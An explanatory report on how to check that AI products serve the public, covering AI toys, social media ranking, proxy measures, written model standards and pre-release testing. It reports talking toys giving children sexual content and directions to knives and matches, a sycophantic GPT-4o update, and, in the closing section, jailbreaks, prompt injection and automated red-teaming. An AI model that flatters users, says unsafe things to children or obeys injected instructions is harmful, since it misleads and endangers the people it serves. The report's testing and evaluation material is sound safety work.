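# Checking That AI in Everyday Products Serves the Public

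## What it means for an AI product to serve the public

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It is now used in chatbots, social media feeds, cars, medical apps, credit checks and toys. The company behind such a product normally knows how many people use it and for how long, but it can't tell from those figures whether users are better off or whether other people are harmed. Checking this takes separate work, both before the product goes on sale and for as long as it stays in use.

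Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy, is a convenient example because much of its history is public. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) explain that in toys like this, a microphone picks up the child's voice, an internet connection carries the words to a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT), and a speaker plays the model's answer. The researchers tested Kumma for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and got it to talk about sex at length and say where to find knives and matches.

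### Who can gain or lose

Users are the people who operate a product or talk to it. Kumma's user is a child and its buyer is a parent, and the two may judge it differently. A product also affects people who never chose it, such as the pedestrian in front of a driverless car, the job applicant whose CV a recruiter's software ranks, or the classmate whose face a pupil puts into a fake photograph. Society as a whole also has interests that can't be seen in any single case, such as whether children who grow up with machine companions learn to get along with each other.

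These interests can conflict even in the design of a toy's microphone. One of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested required the child to hold down a button while speaking. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the speech ended. A third kept its microphone open all the time, which the researchers noticed when the toy joined in a nearby conversation. The open microphone is probably the best design for a four-year-old, who can simply talk, but the worst for a friend who comes to play, whose parents have not agreed to it. If a few million homes have the toy, companies hold a large store of children's voices. Murray and colleagues point out that scammers can use such recordings to clone a child's speech and convince parents that their child has been kidnapped. The toymaker has to pick one design, and if it judges the choice by customer ratings, it leaves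 out the visiting friend's interests.

### Better than what?

Calling a product beneficial means comparing it with what would have happened without it, or with the best alternative to it. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that sellers often market AI toys as educational or as a way to reduce screen time. An hour with one of these toys may well be an improvement if the child would otherwise have watched videos, but it may be a loss if the child would have played with a brother or sister. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, makes roughly this objection to AI toys, arguing that they can displace human relationships and offline play.

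The claim of educational value also has a baseline problem. In a March 2026 letter, senators complained that sellers make the claim without evidence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary-school classes in English as a foreign language. But that chatbot was used in a lesson, and they note that researchers want systems built for particular educational goals, whereas today's toys contain general-purpose chatbots. A company also has some freedom to choose a flattering baseline, so it ought to fix the comparison before it sees any results.

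Harm also needs to be compared with the amount of use. A tester who gets one vile answer from a toy has shown that such answers can happen, but not how often. That is measured by prevalence, the share of users, conversations or trips in which a given behaviour occurs. If the prevalence is one conversation in 10,000 and each toy bear has one conversation a day, 500 bears will produce a bad conversation about every three weeks, and a million bears will produce about a hundred a day.

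### The chain behind one bear

A model developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A product company is an organisation that offers an AI system to the public under its own name, whether or not it trained the model. In 2025, OpenAI was the model developer for the bear Kumma, and FoloToy was the product company. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could select another model through a web page.

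OpenAI could see the traffic through its service. It told PIRG that it monitors this traffic for policy violations and offers companies tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use them. A model developer also may not know that the words come from a six-year-old talking to a teddy bear. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how PIRG tried to sign up as a customer of five model developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

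A model developer can change the model, set the terms of use and cut a customer off. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI cut FoloToy off in November 2025. The effect was limited, since the news agency AFP soon found Kumma on sale at the same price, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. FoloToy later advertised access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, though OpenAI said the ban still stood. PIRG could not tell whether the advertisement was false, whether FoloToy had opened a new account, or whether it was using a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

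The product company has the most control over what the child encounters. It chooses the model, writes the instructions that give the bear its character, adds filters, designs the microphone and sets the recommended age. It also hears complaints first. FoloToy suspended sales after PIRG's report and announced a safety audit of all its products, and by November 2026 the bear was cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). So a product company can fix a good deal without training a model itself, though it may also fail to. Alilo, which makes a talking plastic bunny, promised a rigorous review in December 2025, but PIRG got sexually explicit answers out of the bunny again the following year.

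Retailers don't see the conversations, but they do see the listing, which can be enough to raise a question. Campaigners found many AI toys on Amazon that were promoted for three-year-olds but had an age setting of 16 to 18. A retailer's main power is to refuse to sell a product. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and that, according to Fairplay, it has removed toys from eight brands. Refusing sales is an imprecise measure. The eight brands include Alilo, but also Miko, whose robot PIRG had just found to be improved. It also doesn't affect toys that makers sell from their own websites, as FoloToy did with Kumma.

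Regulators are the furthest from daily use, but they can demand information that nobody else can get. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. Murray and colleagues note that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous goods, has no automatic authority to order a recall, and that virtually all recalls are voluntary. Lawmakers can go further, and California and New York have both passed temporary bans on selling certain AI toys.

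The parent may not know which companies are in the chain. Curio, another toymaker, mentions OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in its fine print, as companies that may receive a child's information. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that a toy's recordings probably go to both the manufacturer and the AI company, and perhaps to other companies from there.

### Why a bear is harder to check than a kettle

Very little of what makes a kettle easy to test applies to a product with a language model inside. A laboratory can test a few kettles and learn something useful about every kettle from the same production line. A kettle's job is simple, and it will work next year much as it does now.

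Nobody can list everything a child might ask a talking doll, but a manufacturer can limit the doll's answers. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent the child's words to a server, where software picked the most relevant reply from thousands of lines that writers had composed in advance. A checker with enough time could have read them all. A generative model composes a new reply each time, so a checker can't read all its possible replies beforehand.

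An AI product can also give different replies to the same question. Murray and colleagues saw this in the toys, and Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it in a more controlled setting. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and ran the identical job five times at the setting that minimises randomness. Across those runs, 5.42% of the questions changed topic at least once. Yorke also tried eight reasonable ways of setting up the task. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different topics depending on the setup. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy either. On 191 questions, all eight setups assigned the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one.

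The percentages for sorting parliamentary questions won't carry over to a toy that talks to a child, but the consequence for testing still applies. Suppose a toy gives a dangerous answer to some question once in a hundred tries. A tester who asks that question 20 times has an 82% chance of never hearing the dangerous answer (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times), and would need to ask about 300 times for a 95% chance of hearing it.

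Products also change after they are tested. FoloToy changed the model behind Kumma without changing the toy's fur or price. Other changes can be less visible, because product companies often call a model by a general name that the developer can attach to a newer version. Yorke used such names, so could not separate the effect of a different setup from the effect of the five months between two experiments.

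Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, that can make the system perform worse even though the product hasn't changed. For example, a new cartoon may change what children ask about, or a harmless word may acquire a sexual meaning that last year's filter doesn't catch.

Finally, the effect of an AI product depends on who uses it and how, whereas the makers of a kettle can more or less assume how people will use it. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the safety filters of two toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so they would protect a child who talks to the toy all afternoon less reliably than one who asks for a single bedtime story.

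### What there is to monitor

Because so much happens only once a product is in use, somebody has to keep measuring after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), document AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table below applies each category to a talking toy.

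| Category | What it asks | Example for a talking toy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers that suit the child's age, this month and last |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Whether the toy holds its internet connection (one that PIRG bought could not) |
| Human factors | Are outputs good, and is the system transparent to people? | Whether children understand that they are talking to a machine |
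| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Whether a stranger can take over the microphone |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws, standards and rules? | Whether the toy respects the legal limits on keeping recordings |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether children who own one play less with others |

NIST staff drafted the categories from 23 papers and had three language models sort the abstracts separately as a check. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. People at the largest workshop had to come up with their own categories before they saw the draft. Two reviewers sorted all the workshop statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The resulting categories give a good picture of what practitioners worry about, but the work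 did not test which monitoring methods are effective.

Rao and colleagues report that people across the field agree monitoring is necessary, but that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Workshop participants found it unclear what exactly to monitor. Correct answers to compare the system's outputs with often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or do not exist. Participants also asked for performance baselines, which record how well the system did at the start so that a later decline can be detected. This is narrower than the baseline for benefit, because a toy can perform exactly as it did at launch and still be worse for the child than a picture book. Participants also kept asking who should do the monitoring, which is a fair question when the model developer, the product company and the retailer each hold part of the information.

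A toy could pass checks on functionality, operations, security and compliance and still do no child any good. Whether a product benefits people is mostly a question of human factors and large-scale impacts, where the list of gaps includes how to define a measure of that benefit.

### From design to withdrawal

Each stage of a product's life has its own check. During design, the company decides what good the product should do, how to measure it and what the baseline is. Before release, the company runs an offline evaluation, which tests the product on stored or written prompts. It also has testers try to make the system fail or cause harm, which is called red-teaming. Someone with the authority to stop the release then has to judge whether the results are good enough.

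A company can check a product as it releases it. In a staged rollout, the company gives the product to a small share of users first and widens the release only if the results are acceptable. In an A/B test, it gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Once the product is in everyday use, the company can monitor how common problems are and whether the product's behavior changes over time, and longer trials can show whether people are better off than the baseline. Some products, such as driverless cars, can also be compared with the safety record of humans doing the same task.

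If the system causes harm or nearly does, the incident should be reported, and the product may need to be rolled back to an earlier version. Outsiders can audit the product at almost any point by examining it against stated criteria. After a substantial update, the product goes through its pre-release tests again.

Withdrawal needs checking as well, because children still have the bears sold before it. The campaigners who wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 asked them to warn families who had already bought AI toys and to offer refunds. Checking the withdrawal of a connected toy also means finding out whether the warning reached the owners, whether the old toys can still connect to a model, and what the companies along the chain did with the recordings.

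## Choosing measures of public benefit

A toymaker that wants its talking bear to be good for children can't measure "good for children" directly, so it has to turn that aim into something it can count. Sellers already claim that such toys are educational. That claim could be defined to mean that four-year-olds who own the bear for three months learn more words than they would have without it. The indicator, which is what gets counted, could be a child's score on a picture-naming test. The company also sets a threshold in advance, a result that determines what it does next. If children with the bear don't score at least, say, two words in 50 higher than children given picture books, the company drops the claim.

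Each step from a public benefit to a measure of it leaves something out. A child can do well at naming pictures but have stopped asking a parent for stories. More indicators would catch more of what is missed, but people will answer only a limited number of questions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, a list of outcomes for testing social media feeds, measures well-being mostly through five World Health Organization questions about mood and energy.

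Companies also tend to choose measures for which they already have data. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops on monitoring called this the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are available, regardless of what the theory or policy question calls for. An internet-connected toy bear records minutes of use automatically, but finding out how it affects children requires testing them. The participants also wanted thresholds that trigger a review or correction, since a company without one can call almost any decline normal.

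### What companies can count

| Indicator | Example | Cost | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Time spent, clicks, return visits | Almost none, since the logs exist | Minutes to days | Why people did it, and whether they are glad they did |
| Instant approval | Thumbs-up or stars right after an answer | Low | Seconds | Later consequences, and everyone who never presses the button |
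| Considered judgement | A later survey on whether the time was well spent | Moderate, with few answers | Days to months | Harms that users don't notice, and harms to other people |
| Outcomes | Reading scores, blood pressure, debt, well-being scales | High, with a comparison group | Months to years | Any effect outside the chosen outcome |

Social media companies have compared these indicators for years, mostly in private. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines published studies and leaked documents with the experience of 18 workshop participants from universities and seven large platforms. Some of its findings are based only on what the participants said.

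Ranking posts by predicted behaviour, such as clicks and comments, brings people back, but the effect depends heavily on which behaviour a company counts. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept using the site. Even so, return visits don't prove that a product benefits people, because those who can't stop using it also come back.

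People use reaction buttons to show approval far more often than disapproval. A 2022 Facebook analysis found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Users can also approve of the wrong things, and they often rate a chatbot highly in conversations where it takes decisions away from them.

Surveys that ask people to think for a moment get closer to what they value. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual posts. Only a small fraction of users see these questions, so the platforms train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters a great deal. Hardly anyone gives less than four out of five, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades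 of good to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also pick a question because it likes the answers. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

Surveying users can also help a company's business. *Retentive Relevance*, a study on a social media platform, found that answers to a forward-looking survey question were better than past engagement at predicting whether people returned the next day. That may persuade a company to run surveys, but it also turns the surveys into a tool for getting people to return.

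Outcomes are the closest measure of the benefit itself, but they are also the hardest to move. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to a feed typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If a small company tests a few hundred customers and finds nothing, it can't tell whether the change had no effect or one too small to detect.

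### Why a good proxy can go bad

A proxy measure is something easy to count that stands in for the benefit that matters. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. We can use simple algebra to estimate how much damage this will do.

Suppose a company is considering many possible changes to its product. Each has a true value V to users, which the company can't see, so it relies on a proxy score P. Let P = V + E, where E is everything else that moves the score, such as luck, novelty or flattery. Assume that V and E both average zero and are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Let a be the variance of V (the square of its standard deviation), b the variance of E, and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

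Now split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = kP + R, and choose k so that R has no covariance with P. That requires

k = Cov(V, P) / Var(P).

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the score therefore tells the company nothing about R, which still averages zero, and the expected value of V at a score of p is just kp. Because P = V + E, the covariance of V with P is a + c and the variance of P is a + b + 2c. So

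E[V | P = p] = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × p.

If the variances are equal and there is no correlation (a = b = 1 and c = 0), the slope is 1/2. A change that raises the score by ten points has, on average, raised the true value by five. The company should discount its apparent gains, but it is still right to pick the change with the highest score.

In the second case, V has a standard deviation of 1, E has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6. Then a = 1, b = 4 and c = −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The slope is (1 − 1.2) / (1 + 4 − 2.4) = −0.2 / 2.6, or about −0.08. When the score is ten points higher, the expected value is now about 0.8 lower, so picking the top scorer is slightly worse than picking at random.

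The sign flips when a + c drops below zero, meaning that the correlation is below minus the standard deviation of V divided by that of E (here, −0.5). This requires E to vary more than V. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same coefficient for selecting everything above a very high score, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. Under that assumption, higher proxy scores always go with higher value on average, although the proxy barely separates better from worse among the very highest scorers. They call this outcome benign. They also give an example in which extreme errors are far more common than a bell curve allows and go with low value, and the goal falls towards its minimum as selection gets stricter.

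In real products, a, b and c are unknown. The second case is plausible wherever the worst material draws the strongest reaction, or where flattery pleases users more than a correct answer does. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. To find out which case applies, a company has to measure something closer to V, at least for a sample of users.

### Facebook's 2018 change

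Facebook had good reasons to look for a better proxy. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a less public motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

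The company used points to measure how "meaningful" an interaction was. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, fellow group members or strangers. As Hagey and Horwitz describe the system, an angry comment earned as many points as a kind one.

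The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. One political party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Facebook's own data scientists warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favoured.

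It is harder to say how much harm this did. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and so had an interest in the outcome, and the Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own conduct. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before the platform existed. Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found many who thought their feeds had got worse. But it had also kept one group on the old ranking for six months, and Cunningham and colleagues report that a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between that group and people with the new ranking. Facebook therefore detected neither the benefit that Zuckerberg had announced nor a decline in well-being.

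However, that comparison can miss harm that affects both groups. If publishers and parties post nastier content to suit the new formula, people on the old ranking see it too, so the difference between the groups can stay near zero while things get worse for both.

### What people click and what they want

Five years later, Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and considered judgement on another platform, Twitter (now X), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each person, without showing them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet,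 including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results afterwards.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the algorithm's selections left people feeling worse about the other side.

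The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and people don't normally rate some 20 tweets in a row as they read. The study also recorded feelings only at single moments, so we can't tell from it whether they last. But it does show that engagement and stated preference differed on this platform, and that the two led to different choices of political tweets.

### Averages and guardrails

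An average can rise even when some users are worse off. If a change makes 90% of users two points better off and 10% ten points worse off, the average rises by 0.8 points, and the company may consider the change a success. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but bad for somebody with an eating disorder. One remedy is to measure outcomes for the people most exposed. YouTube researchers have described a change designed to reduce the "unhealthy" videos seen by the top 5% of their viewers, instead of by the average viewer.

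Results can also differ by political group. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the values expressed by posts, such as tradition or caring, in the feeds of 715 American users of X. The correlation between the values the algorithm promoted and those each user professed averaged −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats but only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans. Reporting only the average for all users would have hidden this difference. The researchers suspect that Democrats reply to posts they dislike and that the algorithm, which weights predicted replies heavily, then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this explanation directly.

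Breaking results down by group makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and the usual 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so a company should name in advance the groups it cares about. It also has to know who belongs to each group. A toymaker can't compare four-year-olds with eight-year-olds unless it collects their ages, which adds to the personal data it stores about children.

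A guardrail measure is one that must not get worse when a company changes a product to improve something else. For example, a team trying to increase return visits might agree not to launch anything that raises the share of users who report bullying. The team has to decide how large a decline it will tolerate, then run an experiment big enough to detect one. With 1,000 people in each group, a test would miss a 0.05 drop in well-being about four times in five, and the team would wrongly conclude that the change was safe.

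A guardrail can also mislead when an experiment is too short. Cunningham and colleagues note that launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The reverse happened when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group within three months.

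Companies also choose which measure a guardrail protects. In 2020 Facebook's integrity staff proposed removing, across the whole platform, a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on civic and health posts had reduced false content. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions score. The guardrail here protected engagement, so a change that reduced falsehoods could launch only if it did not materially lower engagement.

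### Standards of conduct

A company can also write down how its product should behave and check whether it does. This suits chatbots, where a single conversation can be clearly good or bad regardless of the averages. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document separates hard rules, which neither users nor product companies can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and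 act for themselves.

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion. It mostly favours judgement over strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw, but it acknowledges that rules make violations easier to identify. That advantage matters considerably to a checker, because two people can agree far more easily on whether a model gave instructions for a bomb than on whether it behaved like a good friend.

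OpenAI tries to make its Model Spec specific enough that a reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking it. It has also published a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible. As with any indicator, a company can make the share of scenarios its model passes look better than it should. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. If the test scenarios are similarly easy, a high pass rate is little evidence that a model handles difficult cases well.

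Both companies admit that their models don't always follow their written standards. OpenAI also points out that its document describes the model and not the whole product, so a parent can't learn from it what a toy bear's microphone records. A model can also follow its standards completely and still leave a pupil no better at algebra, so written standards can supplement outcome measures but can't replace them.

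### Who decides what is good for users

Every measure in this section favours somebody's idea of a good life. Clicks reflect what people do, surveys reflect what they say later, and a written standard reflects what its writers think. Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes the common ground in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic." Problems arise when a company can't look out for people without being paternalistic.

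One side would leave the decision to users. On this view, adults may waste an evening on silly videos if they like, and a company that stops them is replacing their taste with its own. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because survey answers can predict behaviour poorly. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business.

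The other side answers that people's choices depend on what the company has put in front of them. Internal Meta figures revealed in a 2023 court case, and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, illustrate this. When users of Meta's apps had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. Meta had to choose one default or the other, so it could not leave the decision entirely to users.

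Those who favor free choice can best reply with the same figures. If 35% left the counts hidden, about 65% chose to restore them, so most people clearly rejected the company's protection. The protection also did little on average. An Instagram study found that hiding likes cut reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

Defenders of considered interests can also reasonably reply that the company can use the user's idea of the good rather than its own. Askell and Carlsmith accept any reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude should just write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different sort of help. Protection can also be mild. OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, and an adult can ignore them.

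For adults, this second reply seems stronger, as long as the company asks people what they want on reflection and lets them switch the protection off. A company that only guesses at users' deeper wishes is again imposing its own. The argument from free choice is much weaker for a four-year-old with a bear, and OpenAI itself adds safeguards for users under 18.

Knowing what users want on reflection still doesn't settle what is good for everyone else. Milli and colleagues took the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and rebuilt the feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A real feed has more tweets to choose from, so it might turn out differently. When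 the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without crowding out tweets from the other side. The researchers chose that tie-break on behalf of people who weren't in the survey.

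## Testing before release

A company can apply some of its chosen measures before releasing the product. Faults are usually cheapest to fix at this stage, and testers can run tests that would be wrong to run on the public. The table lists the main tests.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Stored or written prompts, with answers or a marking scheme | A score | What real users type, and what they do with the reply |
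| Red-teaming | Testers or attacking programs, with a budget of time | Ways to make the system fail | How often ordinary users meet those failures |
| Simulated users | A language model told to play a user | Whole conversations, with grades | How real people leave things out or misread advice |
| Trial with people | Volunteers with a task to do | Their decisions, next to those of a control group | Rare failures, and behaviour when the stakes are real |
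| Replay | Past conversations with an older model | Forecast rates of known problems | Very rare failures, and new kinds of use |

### Written questions

An offline evaluation needs a set of prompts and a way to mark the replies. Multiple-choice exams are the simplest kind because a computer can mark them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, recommends such exams as an inexpensive check that a model has basic medical knowledge. It also warns about contamination, which happens when exam questions appear in a model's training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

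People don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, though, so somebody has to judge their free-text replies. Doctors are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model mark the replies against written criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench works this way, and its scores depend heavily on the marking rules. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, gives scores with and without a correction for length. The correction changes which of two models scores higher. The older one, GPT-5.1, averaged 4,222 characters per answer and scored 64.2 without the correction and 50.9 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were less than half as long, scored 55.6 without it and 57.0 with it.

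A test can also become less useful over time. On the length-corrected HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, no better than the 57.7 GPT-5 had scored a year earlier, and OpenAI thinks the test can barely distinguish between the best models any more. On a newer version for clinicians' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5 scored 46.2.

When AI graders judge a model's replies, their grading needs checking too. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician re-graded 16 replies without seeing the AI graders' verdicts. Agreement was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But in one case both AI graders thought the model had told the patient to get care within a day or two, while the clinician thought it had put off the decision when it should have recommended urgent care. With only 16 replies and one clinician,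 who was also a co-author, the check can't show how common such misreadings are.

Ratings from ordinary users are a weak test of whether an AI product's answers are accurate. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions that patients might ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated them all favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were, if anything, harder for the laypeople to understand. The groups were small and the laypeople averaged about 25 years old, but the result fits the weakness of thumbs-up buttons, which is that people can't easily mark down an error they don't recognise.

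The form of the question also matters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the urgency of medical cases. The overall result was 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in another. The background instructions also differed between the formats, so the researchers could not say how much of the gap came from the wording of the cases.

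A product's settings affect what its test scores mean. In August 2026 OpenAI said it runs safety tests on its models at their lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use them, and capability tests at the highest. A company that tested safety only at the highest setting would be testing a version of the product that few of its customers use.

### What a clean test proves

If a company runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate might be zero, or it might be higher and the company was lucky. For any given failure rate, we can calculate the chance of seeing no failures in that many tests.

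Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. We want the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so we solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent, representative tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations, though it may be far lower. To rule out more than 100 failures in 100 million conversations with the same confidence, a company needs about three million tests without a failure.

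The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 200 variations on each of 50 questions, the 10,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 50 would. The rule also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users will send. If they aren't, the result doesn't support a definite conclusion about users. The marker must also notice every failure. If it misses half of them, the ceiling doubles to 6/n.

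Developers deliberately break the second assumption in most written test sets. OpenAI builds one of its main sets from real conversations in which its earlier models did badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Such a set can show whether a known weakness has improved, but applying the rule of three to its results can't predict how often the model will fail in everyday use.

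### Attacking the product

Random sampling is very unlikely to find behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations, so red-teamers deliberately try to trigger it. Two common attacks are the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the system will read while doing a task for its user.

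Much of this work is now automated. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks that would work against GPT-5.6 across many requests. It also tests each model against a set of known injection attacks. On attacks that arrive through search results and similar tools, the score rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On attacks through connected services, GPT-5.5 had a perfect score of 1.000, so those tests can reveal few further weaknesses. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trains to invent new attacks.

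OpenAI also brings in outsiders, including specialists who try the model on real tasks from their fields. A chemist may notice a dangerous answer that a software engineer would miss.

Red-teaming doesn't measure how often failures occur in practice, and a jailbreak that took a skilled attacker two days may never affect an ordinary user. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *GPT-5.6*, a review of the system card, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into hateful statements as long as hateful output is rare in normal use. That argument is reasonable for insults but poor for help with a biological weapon, where a single success by a determined person could be a disaster.

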